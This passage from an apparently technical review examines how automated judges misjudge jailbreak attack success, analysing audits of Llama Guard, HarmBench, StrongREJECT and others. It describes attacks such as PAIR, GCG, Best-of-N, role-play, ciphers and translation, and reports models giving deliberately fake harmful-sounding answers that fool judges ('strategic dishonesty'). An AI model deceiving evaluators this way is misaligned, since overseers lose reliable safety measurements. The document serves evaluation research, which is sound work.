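With 45 responses, Solar's F1 of 54.2 is possible only with 13 hits and 22 mistakes or 16 hits and 27 mistakes, so Llama Guard mislabelled about half of Solar's responses or more. It must have done much better on Llama 2, because a judge's average confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than its ECE, and most of Llama Guard's labels in these tests had a confidence above 90%. If its average confidence on Llama 2 was 95%, it mislabelled at most 16% of the responses. Llama Guard's F1 was lower on Llama 2, but it probably made mistakes about three times as often on Solar.

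That is good evidence that Llama Guard's overall error rate differs between models. Its TPR and FPR could still be the same for every model, because a judge that misses many harmful responses will make more errors on models that comply more often.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges' training data explains the variation, which is plausible, but this table only weakly supports it. Aegis Guard was trained on Mistral's responses and Llama Guard on those of Meta's own models, while HarmBench's classifiers and WildGuard were trained on a more varied set. Consistent with the suggestion, the two Aegis judges have the widest ranges of F1, and the stricter one scored best on Zephyr, which is built on Mistral. But nearly every judge did well on Zephyr. Llama Guard 2 also varied less between models than HarmBench's Llama classifier, with a range of 19 points against 29, although Llama Guard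 2's training data was supposedly narrower.

### Models with unusual ways of declining

A more specific reason for unequal error is that models decline in different ways, and a judge may not recognise all of them. The clearest example is the safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 mentioned above, described in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko et al., 2024). The model sometimes repeated the structure of the requested answer without filling it in, and both judges, a set of rules and a prompted GPT-4, often misclassified this.

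Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed the problem during their experiments and were not auditing the judges, so it is uncertain how much the mistakes changed the results. Unlike the mistakes behind the F1 scores, whose direction is unclear, these all make Claude 2.1 look less safe. They were rare on other models, so they raise Claude 2.1's ASR relative to that of the other models.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests one way such mistakes can happen. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced every response with a single blank space, which is harmless whatever the request, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to label the response. After unsafe requests, the judges gave "safe" an average probability of 29% (Llama Guard), 21.5% (Llama Guard 2) and 16.4% (Llama Guard 3), compared with 62% to 63% after safe requests. The judges were apparently scoring the request along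 with the response. Every request in a jailbreak test is harmful, so a target model that declines with an empty message could trigger many false alarms, whereas a refusal in a full sentence gives the judge some evidence that the response is safe.

Safety training can also change how a model declines, which matters when a tester compares a model before and after a defence. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, here for signs of harmful output. The trained models complied less but almost never refused outright. At the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses. Instead, the models steered the request towards something benign, appeared to comply without giving usable instructions, or produced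 disrupted text, which was particularly common with Mistral.

A phrase list that only recognises explicit refusals would count about 99% of these responses as successful attacks. If the model refused openly before the training, the ASR could go up even though the defence had worked. A better judge would avoid the worst of these errors, but it would still have to recognise three kinds of harmless response that were rare in the original model. The paper describes the responses but does not measure any judge's error on them, so the size of the effect with a modern judge is unknown.

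### Answers that only sound harmful

Judges are probably most likely to make mistakes when a target model pretends to comply. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) use "strategic dishonesty" to describe models answering harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise useless. This gives a model trained to be both helpful and harmless an alternative to refusing or complying, but it sacrifices honesty.

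A hypothetical example shows how this could distort a comparison. Two models each give real help with 20% of harmful requests. Model A refuses the other 80%, while model B refuses 40% and gives fake answers to the remaining 40%. A judge that classifies every refusal and real answer correctly, but counts every fake answer as real help, reports an ASR of 20% for model A and 60% for model B. Its FPR is zero on model A and 50% on model B, so a tester who checked the judge only on model A would find no errors.

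Panfilov and colleagues found that models' tendency to choose dishonesty varied in ways that were hard to predict, even within the same family, and that more capable models were better at being dishonest. Both findings suggest that a judge's error on one model poorly predicts its error on another.

How often models do this is less clear. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes two experiments in the 2025 version of the work. In one, models answered multiple-choice questions about how they would handle harmful requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose dishonesty 59% of the time. In the other, the researchers told models to write fake harmful answers, and the fakes fooled all eight judges tested, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT. According to the digest, neither experiment establishes that models fake answers without being told to, either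 in benchmarks or with real users.

Panfilov and colleagues take the stronger view that strategic dishonesty already affects safety evaluations. The multiple-choice results make that believable, but they show the models' stated preferences, not how often the models fake responses. The experiments do show that the judges can't reliably detect fakes when a model produces them. Probes on the models' internal activity detected the fakes reliably, but a tester who has only the response text can't use them.

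Whether a judge is wrong to score a fake as harmful also depends on the definition of success. StrongREJECT measures how much a response helps an attacker, so a high score for a sabotaged keylogger is a mistake. Under HarmBench's rule, a clear attempt counts as a success even if the program fails. Because a program that a model broke on purpose can look exactly like one it broke by accident, annotators following this rule would probably label both as harmful, and the judge would appear to be right. An audit based on HarmBench's labels, such as that of Liu and colleagues, could therefore miss this problem entirely. Even under StrongREJECT's stricter standard, annotators would need enough expertise to spot the flaw.

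Models can also give useless answers without any apparent strategy. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares several ways of removing a model's safeguards. Models rewarded for harmful compliance through reinforcement learning gave answers that looked compliant whether or not they could do what the user asked. On a separate test about things that don't exist, they invented information almost every time. Models trained on examples of harmful answers also accepted most of these false premises, but their responses were often confused. Abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals, mostly left the model closer to its original behaviour.

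The reinforcement-learning models invented far less after fifty more training steps that rewarded them for admitting when they couldn't complete a request, and the drop was larger for Llama than for Qwen. So two models trained the same way can still differ in how much of their apparent compliance is made up. A judge that can't check facts would overstate the useful harm from the model that invents more. The study did not test this directly, since it measured the models' behaviour and not the judges' accuracy.

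### Judges that favour text like their own

A prompted judge is a language model, and it sometimes scores responses from the same model or a closely related one. Chouldechova and colleagues include this among their reasons to expect unequal error, citing work by Wataoka and colleagues on self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output. In that work, judges compared the quality of two chatbot responses, so it doesn't establish that judges also mislabel harm in their own output.

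If they did, the error could make related models look safer or more dangerous, depending on the rubric. A judge deciding whether a response is safe might be lenient towards familiar text and miss more of the harmful responses, which would lower its relatives' ASRs. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the judge rates how specific and convincing a response is. A judge that rates its own style as more convincing would give its relatives higher harm scores, which would raise their ASRs.

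HarmBench's two classifiers allow a small check of whether judges do worse on their own model family, because one is built on Llama 2 and the other on Mistral. On Llama 2's responses, the Llama classifier scored 70.6 and the Mistral classifier 80.0, while both scored 94.5 on responses from Zephyr, which is related to Mistral. The gap on Llama 2 is weak evidence of trouble with a judge's own family, because it may reflect only four responses. If both classifiers caught the same 12 harmful responses, the Llama classifier raised ten false alarms and the Mistral classifier six. The classifiers also differ in size and training, which could affect their scores. A proper test would have judges from several families score the same labelled responses, and would check whether each judge's TPR and FPR shift more on its own family than the other judges' rates do on that family.

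### Superseded models

Liu and colleagues' ten target models date from 2023, as does Claude 2.1, and developers have since replaced all of them several times. These results are good evidence that a judge's accuracy can depend on the target model, but not of how large the differences are for current systems. Newer models may cause fewer false alarms because they produce less of the confused text that older models wrote under attack. They may also cause more if they have become better at writing convincing fakes. The size of each effect could vary by model, so it is hard to guess whether false alarms have risen or fallen overall.

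A larger audit from 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* by Schwinn and colleagues, also found that accuracy depended strongly on the target model, though it covered only four models, all open. The researchers say they left out proprietary models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, which would make the audit impossible to repeat, and because submitting harmful requests often got their accounts suspended. The companies face neither obstacle with their own models, and are in a better position to run such audits.

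Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely measure the judge's performance separately for each target model, and recommend reporting it. An auditor needs about 140 labelled harmless responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a difference between an FPR of 15% on one model and 5% on another. The largest set in Liu and colleagues' study had 69 responses in total, including harmful ones.

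## Human-labelled audits across attack methods

StrongREJECT (2024) included an early attempt to measure judge error separately for each attack. To test their rubric, Souly and colleagues collected 17 attacks from social media and earlier papers, including persona prompts, encodings and translations. They ran these attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral with its safety training removed. Few of the attacks worked on the first three models, and the clearly harmful answers required for the test came from Dolphin.

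Five labellers rated each of the 1,361 responses from 1 (useless to an attacker) to 5 (everything the attacker asked for). Under the guidelines, they had to check facts with a web search and take off points for errors. The reference label was the median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table shows how seven of the nine judges compared with this label.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation with humans |
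|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's Llama classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the attacks matches the humans' ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It uses responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only safety-trained target with labels for all 17 attacks.

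With only 17 attacks, the phrase list's −0.39 could differ from zero by chance, but it is far from 1. A judge with a positive J and the same error rates on every attack should rank the attacks in roughly the right order. So either the phrase list barely separated harmful from harmless responses, or its error rates differed a lot between attacks.

The second explanation fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the attacks best at overcoming refusals also tend to make the answers worse. Two experiments support that finding. In one, they ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, which rarely refuses, so any difference in its scores would come from the quality of its answers. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. A phrase list counts the bad answers as successes, so it has the most false alarms on the attacks that look strongest.

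Both versions of StrongREJECT stayed close to the human scores on every attack, while every older judge was far off on at least one. But the comparison for each attack uses the mean absolute error, which ignores direction, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors favour one attack over another. The average bias could also be near zero because positive bias on some attacks cancels out negative bias on others. Small differences would be hard to detect with about 29 labelled responses for each combination of attack and target model.

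### Hallucinated answers counted as successes

A model under attack may also give an answer that is fluent, on topic and wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, call such answers hallucinations, a term they also apply to answers that argue against the request, drift away from it or make no sense. Their judge, BabyBLUE, runs further checks on the responses that HarmBench's classifier flags. Depending on the request, it may run the code in an isolated environment or compare the answer with an expert-written reference.

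Human experts reviewed 200 responses and found 90 of them harmful, a true rate of 45%. The published counts give these error rates:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 44% | 50% | −0.06 | 47.5% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78% | 36% | 0.41 | 55% |
| BabyBLUE | 76% | 10% | 0.66 | 39.5% |

The phrase list gives the most accurate attack success rate (ASR) of the three, even though its labels are no better than chance, because its 55 false alarms nearly cancel its 50 misses. On another attack with a different mix of errors, they might not cancel.

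Some of the HarmBench classifier's 40 false alarms come from a difference in definitions. Its rule counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result doesn't work, while Mei and colleagues require the answer to be usable. The error rates above apply only to the usability standard.

The 200 responses are pooled across many attacks, so they don't show which attacks cause the false alarms. A separate experiment gives a hint. It used 100 new or modified requests, many in areas where factual errors matter, such as chemistry and computer intrusion. Its attacks included PEZ, which automatically searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language.

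| Target model | HarmBench: PEZ | HarmBench: PAIR | BabyBLUE: PEZ | BabyBLUE: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 47% | 20% | 31% |

PEZ is the stronger attack on all four models according to HarmBench's classifier, but PAIR is stronger according to BabyBLUE. Mei and colleagues point out that attacks like PEZ can put unreadable text into the prompt and get incoherent answers back, which would explain why PEZ loses more of its successes under BabyBLUE. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, however, so BabyBLUE might instead be missing more of PEZ's real successes. Some of the gaps are also only a few responses.

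### Six judges on two labelled sets

In September 2026, Mu ran six judges on two existing sets of human-labelled responses. Five need a general-purpose language model, and for all five Mu used the same version of Qwen with its refusals removed. The sixth is HarmBench's classifier.

The first set, JailbreakQR, comes from *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and has 400 responses, including refusals, from four target models under five attacks. The second, JailMeter-Eva, comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which kept only GPT-4o-mini responses that contained no refusal phrase. Of the 330 that remained, 73 were harmful. The attacks include nested fiction, requests disguised as code and conversations that escalate over several turns.

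Mu counted JailbreakQR's "partially successful" responses as harmful, whereas JailMeter-Eva requires a complete answer. A judge that flags an incomplete but useful answer could therefore be correct on JailbreakQR but raise a false alarm on JailMeter-Eva.

JADES, the judge that scores an answer against sub-questions, did best on both. On JailbreakQR it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had an FPR of 5.8%. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. For JailMeter-Eva, Mu's published scores are precise enough to recover the number of mistakes for three of the judges:

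| Judge | Misses, out of 73 | False alarms, out of 257 | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 6 | 10 | 92% | 3.9% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 8 | 15 | 89% | 5.8% | 24% |
| JailbreakBench | 18 | 30 | 75% | 11.7% | 26% |

The true rate is 22%, so even JailbreakBench, with 48 mistakes, overstates it by less than four points. Mu warns that each set came from researchers who were also proposing a judge, so the set and the judge may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as success. JADES's first place on the JailMeter set is therefore more convincing than its first place on its own set.

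These results depend on which language model the judges run on. Mu ran the StrongREJECT rubric on Qwen, and it caught 89% of the harmful responses in JailMeter-Eva. When Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini, it caught 26%.

Mu's paper lists consistency across attack families among its aims, but its reported scores pool all the attacks in each set, which could hide large differences between them. If the eight attacks in JailMeter-Eva contributed equally, each would have about 32 harmless responses. JADES's ten false alarms could be spread evenly across the attacks, or they could all fall on one, in which case JADES would have an FPR of 31% on that attack and zero on the rest. The top judges kept their order across the two sets, which is mildly reassuring because the sets share only one attack, PAIR, but this doesn't establish that any judge is equally accurate on role-play and code attacks.

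### Leftovers from role-play and rewriting

The developers of these two judges do give reasons to expect differences. A response to a role-play attack may open in the persona's voice, promise to help with anything and then supply nothing useful. Chu and colleagues argue that such traces of the prompt easily mislead a judge that gives a single overall verdict.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the idea that irrelevant text in a response causes judge errors. When GPT-4o-mini judged the full responses in JailMeter-Eva, it made 22 false alarms and missed 18 harmful answers. False alarms fell to 5 and misses to 4 when it first picked out the passages relevant to the request, refined the selection and judged only those. The extra steps also gave the model more chances to reason about each response, so removing irrelevant text may not account for the whole improvement. If it accounts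 for much of it, attacks that leave more irrelevant text in the response should cause more errors.

Rewriting the request can cause a different mistake, because the target model may fully answer a version that no longer asks for what the attacker originally wanted. Huang and colleagues saw this with attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly optimise a request. Chu and colleagues found something similar when they rescored five attacks with JADES. Complete answers made up at most a quarter of any attack's successes, and only 5% for PAIR on Vicuna. A tester who counts partial answers as successes could therefore rank PAIR much higher than one who doesn't.

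### *A Coin Flip for Safety*

The largest of these audits is also the most pessimistic. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and tested four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma model and Qwen 3 32B. They used four attacks, plus direct requests sampled many times as a baseline:

- GCG, an optimised-suffix attack.
- GCG-REINFORCE, which adds a judge's feedback to GCG's search for a suffix.
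- PAIR.
- Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response most likely to be harmful according to a judge.

The attacks differ in how much they depend on a judge. GCG-REINFORCE could learn to produce text that the judge mislabels. Best-of-N doesn't learn, but its thousands of attempts give the judge many chances to raise a false alarm, as the best-of-K calculation above showed. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern about their own tests, where the model that scored the final responses also helped some attacks write prompts or choose promising attempts.

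The researchers ran the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT on all the responses, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. The labels run from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counts as harmful. Labellers judged whether the target model tried to comply, not whether the information was correct, so a program that doesn't run could still count as harmful.

This produced 6,642 labels, 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts must be right, because the paper also reports that each level from 1 to 5 has fewer responses than the one before, so the top three levels can't hold more than 60% of the total. StrongREJECT's precision on these responses was therefore 22% according to the human labels.

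The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis Guard, HarmBench's Llama classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and target model. The judges did little better than the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

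Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for the large Gemma model. Because the subset is balanced, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or −0.10 and +0.16. But the 20 combinations average only 137 responses each, so 45% accuracy is consistent with random guessing. The 13-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a difference when the pair was picked out from 80 results.

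Changing the cut-off would not have made the judges accurate. A judge's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any cut-off. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG.

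Mistakes in the human labels explain only part of these low scores. The researchers reviewed 90 labels and agreed with 95%. If labellers mislabelled 5% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, about 19% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong, because far more responses were harmless. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced subset, still far above 57%.

### The effect of labelling only flagged responses

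The near-chance accuracy applies to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, a small and difficult part of the target models' output. Selecting responses this way causes a distortion that medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when only patients with a positive first test get the definitive one.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them, of which 22 are harmful. A second judge guesses at random on those 100 and correctly calls the other 900 harmless. On the flagged responses, its accuracy and FPR are both 50%, but across all 1,000 responses its accuracy is 95% and its FPR is 4%. It would report an ASR of about 5% when the true rate is 2.2%, so a judge with high accuracy on a random sample can still report more than double the true ASR when that rate is low.

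The audit can't show most false negatives because no person labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. It therefore can't estimate StrongREJECT's TPR. It shows the other judges' misses only on responses that StrongREJECT caught, which may be easier to recognise than the ones StrongREJECT missed.

The filter also limits a finding about how attacks progress. Human harm ratings, which cover only flagged responses, stayed roughly flat as the attacks optimised their prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that optimisation does not make responses more harmful. But if an optimised attack produces twice as many flagged responses and the same share are correctly flagged, the ratings can stay flat while the number of harmful responses doubles. The researchers partly acknowledge this, noting that the filter probably removed most refusals from the early stages.

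The researchers left unflagged responses out because most would be obvious refusals, and labelling them all would have used up the budget. A random sample would have been enough. If m is the share of unflagged responses that are harmful, then

θ = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × m

With an ASR of 5% and a precision of 22%, the first term is 1.1%. An m of 1% adds 0.95 percentage points, which almost doubles the estimate. Checking about 300 unflagged responses and finding none harmful would put m below 1% with 95% confidence.

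### Scaling by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N has the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it.

The result is the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful:

ASR × precision = θ × TPR

Multiplying the judge's ASR by its precision removes the false alarms but does not add back the successful attacks the judge missed, so it understates θ unless the judge misses none. In the first invented table, the judge's ASR was 45% and its precision was 0.80, which gives 36%, while the true rate was 40%.

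When the TPR differs between attacks, the scaled rates can still be in the wrong order. For example, an attack with a true rate of 30% and a TPR of 0.60 has a scaled rate of 18%, while one with a true rate of 20% and a TPR of 0.95 has a scaled rate of 19%. Because the audit did not measure TPR, its corrected ranking may contain this kind of error.

Best-of-N's ASR counts requests for which the judge flagged at least one response, while precision applies to a single flagged response. Multiplying the two estimates how often an attack that stops at the first flagged response has obtained a harmful one. If the attack instead collects five flagged responses to the same request, each with an independent 20% chance of being harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is. The paper shows this probability rising with the number of flagged responses, and recommends collecting several for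 each request. Best-of-N's fall to last place is therefore good evidence that many of its first successes are false alarms, but weaker evidence that an attacker who keeps going, and can recognise a useful answer, would do worse with it than with the other attacks.

Nor can a tester borrow the paper's precision figures for another experiment, where the share of harmful responses may be different.

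### Judges that fail on the same responses

The other four judges' accuracy was near 50%, which suggests that they mostly misjudged the same responses as StrongREJECT. If their mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's, they would have had their usual TPR and FPR on the responses it flagged. Selecting hard cases therefore doesn't fully explain their low accuracy.

The researchers checked this directly by measuring each judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on these responses. The researchers also collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label, and released them as JudgeStressTest, a set for testing future judges. If four judges had an average accuracy of 53% to 57% and their mistakes were unrelated, the balanced subset would have contained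 only about 600 to 740 such responses.

Agreement between judges is therefore a poor sign that they are right. The paper measures it with a score based on p, the share of judges that call a response harmful:

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. Averaging their scores did not help much, so adding a second or third judge of this kind may make a tester more confident in results that are no more accurate.

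The paper's other proposal is ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that judges handle best. Judges average 70% accuracy on these. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because the same labels were used to choose the requests and to score the judges. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, choosing the 41 with the highest measured accuracy, based on about 66 labels each, would raise the average by roughly 3 to 6 points. Dropping the hard requests also changes what the test covers. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest, a test built this way will contain less subtle propaganda.

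### Why the audits disagree

All of these audits include HarmBench's Llama classifier, and its results range from nearly unbiased to no better than chance. The next table compares four of them by the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

| Labelled responses | Score of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|
| JailbreakQR, refusals included | about 88% |
| JailMeter-Eva, most refusals removed | 82% |
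| Mei and colleagues, half from requests chosen to expose hallucinations | 71% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety*, only responses flagged by StrongREJECT | 45% and 58% (direct requests, two models) |

The score drops as the selected responses get harder to label, so sampling is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Refusals are easy to label, and a set that includes many of them inflates every judge's score.

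Sampling can also explain why StrongREJECT had near-zero bias in 2024 but 22% precision in 2026. Souly and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version gave harmless responses an average score of 0.035. If about 3.5% of harmless responses cross the cut-off and the judge catches 90% of harmful ones, its precision would be 22% in a test where about 1% of responses are harmful. That rate is believable for an attack that makes thousands of attempts, so precision could be this low even if the judge had not got worse.

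The definitions of harm also differ, but that difference has the opposite effect. Souly and colleagues took off points for factual errors, and JailMeter-Eva requires a complete answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful and ignores accuracy, so more responses should count as harmful and fewer flags should be false alarms. Under a stricter definition, StrongREJECT's precision on those responses would probably have been even lower than 22%.

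The attacks and target models probably also matter. Accuracy varied with both in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used one filter and one definition of harm throughout. It is hard to say how much they contribute to the gap between the 2024 and 2026 audits, because the audits shared no target model and sampled responses differently. The 2024 set consisted largely of hand-written prompts and included many clearly harmful answers from Dolphin. The 2026 audit used automated search and heavy resampling, partly against a model with only a billion parameters, which is more likely to write muddled answers that neither refuse nor help.

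## Judge error in other languages, ciphers and code

Researchers have mostly checked automated judges on ordinary English prose. When a target model answers in Telugu, in a cipher or as a program, the judge either reads the response directly or works from a translated or decoded version. Each method adds its own errors. These errors are unlikely to affect all the attacks and target models in a comparison equally, because the response format depends on the attack and on how well the target model handles that format.

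### What translation and decoding add

A judge that reads the original text has to know the language well enough to tell a refusal from an answer. Translating first avoids this, but some meaning gets lost. Suppose that translation removes the harmful substance from a share t of the harmful responses, for example by garbling the name of a chemical, and that the judge then treats these responses like harmless ones. The true positive rate of the whole process is

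TPR after translation = (1 − t) × TPR + t × FPR

If translation leaves harmless responses unchanged, the FPR stays the same and Youden's J shrinks to (1 − t) × J. For the judge in the first invented table (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.15), a t of 0.2 lowers the TPR to 0.75. If the true success rate is 40% in both English and the second language, the expected ASRs are 45% and 39%, so the model would look safer in the second language only because of the translation.

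A simple program can usually decode a cipher exactly, but the target model may make mistakes when it encodes its answer. If it gets one letter in 20 wrong at random, a five-letter word will be correct 77% of the time and a twelve-letter word only 54% of the time. Long technical terms, which may matter most to an attacker, would contain errors most often.

Other errors raise the ASR, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) altered each of 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including translation and encryption, and found that this could make responses harder to score. Some models only repeated a translated request, and some answered an encrypted one with nonsense. Persuasive rewording sometimes produced a bulleted list that looked like an answer but didn't help with the request. Xie and colleagues count all three as refusals,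 because their definition of compliance requires substantial content that helps with the request.

Repeated requests are a particular problem for a judge that works in English, because a request translated back into English is a harmful text with no refusal in it. Nguyen and colleagues found 31 such echoes among Vicuna's 50 responses. A judge that flagged all of them would produce an ASR of at least 62% on that sample, even though none of the 31 is a useful answer. Echoes like these may be one reason why low-resource-language attacks can score 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

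### The joint testing exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge model with human annotators in ten languages. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran the comparison. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though some languages received only part of the set. The annotators and a third, unnamed model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

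The judge and the annotators disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The other four were English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

These percentages don't show the direction of the errors, and they probably overstate the disagreement about harm. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about whether it was a refusal. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 responses from each of two models, covering every category except jailbreaking. Of those 800 responses, 59 had different acceptability labels and another 159 differed only on refusal. An ASR that counts harmful responses depends only on the acceptability label.

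| Japanese prompts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 of 400 (20.3%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 11 of 400 (2.8%) |
| Misses | 40 | 19 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| TPR | 51% | 37% |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable responses and 63% of the second's. These misses shrank the gap between the models' rates of unacceptable responses from 12.8 percentage points to 7.5, but made the first model look 3.7 times as unsafe as the second instead of 2.7 times. The difference in miss rates could easily be due to chance, since the second model gave only 30 unacceptable responses.

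The annotators could see the judge's labels and which model had written each response. Some may have been reluctant to overrule the judge, so it may have made more mistakes than the table shows, including false alarms. The Japanese team recommends hiding this information in future.

For the other languages, Vij and colleagues give examples but no comparable counts. Most of these examples show errors in the same direction. Disagreement most commonly arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful content, and the judge often accepted such responses. In one Telugu case, the model listed steps for an unauthorised deepfake advertisement and added a short section on ethics, which the judge cited as its reason for accepting the response. Farsi responses sometimes included an unsafe detail near the end that the judge missed. The same mistake also occurred in English, mainly on privacy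 questions, so language alone doesn't explain it.

The judge also flagged some Kiswahili responses that the Kenyan team found acceptable, and the team suggested that it was too conservative. The Cantonese annotator found that the judge accepted encouragement of harmful ideas if the response contained no detailed steps, but also failed to recognise that some sensitive information is deliberately public. The judge may therefore understate harm in one language and overstate it in another, but without counts the size of these errors is unknown.

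The language of the prompt also does not reliably predict the language of the response the judge reads. On the prompts behind the Japanese table, 62% of the outputs were in English. Given the same Cantonese prompts, one model replied entirely in English half of the time and the other only 3% of the time. Suppose a judge had no signed error on English responses but understated the success rate by 10 points on all others. Its signed error would be −5 points for the first model and −9.7 for the second.

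Differences between annotators and prompts may account for some of the variation between languages. Many languages had only one or a few annotators, and the English and French annotators gave different labels to similar answers about disabling copyright protection. Translation also changed some requests. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent.

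### Equal agreement with opposite errors

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *IndicSafeEval*. They tested five open models in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, using harmful requests reworded with persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and native speakers scored 100 responses in each language on the same scale.

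They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the scores reduced to safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.84 in Hindi, 0.81 in Marathi and 1.00 in Punjabi. For Bengali, the paper gives 0.84 in the text and 0.89 in a table.

Like accuracy, kappa can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. In this invented example, each language has 100 responses, of which 50 are truly harmful.

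| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Measured ASR | 58% | 42% |

The two languages have the same true rate, so the judge alone creates the 16-point gap.

Mondal and colleagues published the success rates according to both the judge and the annotators. The judge's rate was higher in all four languages, by 8 percentage points in Bengali (88% against 80%), 7 in Marathi, 5 in Hindi and 4 in Punjabi. Because the judge overestimated success by similar amounts in each language, these errors would mostly cancel in a comparison between languages. With 100 responses per language, the differences between the errors could be due to chance.

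The kappa scores treat a rating of 3 or more as unsafe, while the ASR counts only ratings of 4 and 5, so kappa measures agreement at a different cut-off from the one used for the main results. This can explain why Punjabi has perfect agreement but a 4-point gap. The labelled samples also look unrepresentative. The judge's ASR was 54% on the Hindi sample, but at least 68% for each of the five models on the full Hindi benchmark. A random sample of 100 would have an ASR that low well under 1% of the time, so the signed errors may not carry over to the full benchmark.

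Other human checks show that real judges with similar levels of agreement can make opposite errors. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a defence for models that accept audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studies how language and tense affect safety. The next table compares their results with those for the first model in the Japanese test.

| Human check | Responses | Agreement on harm | False alarms | Misses | Signed error |
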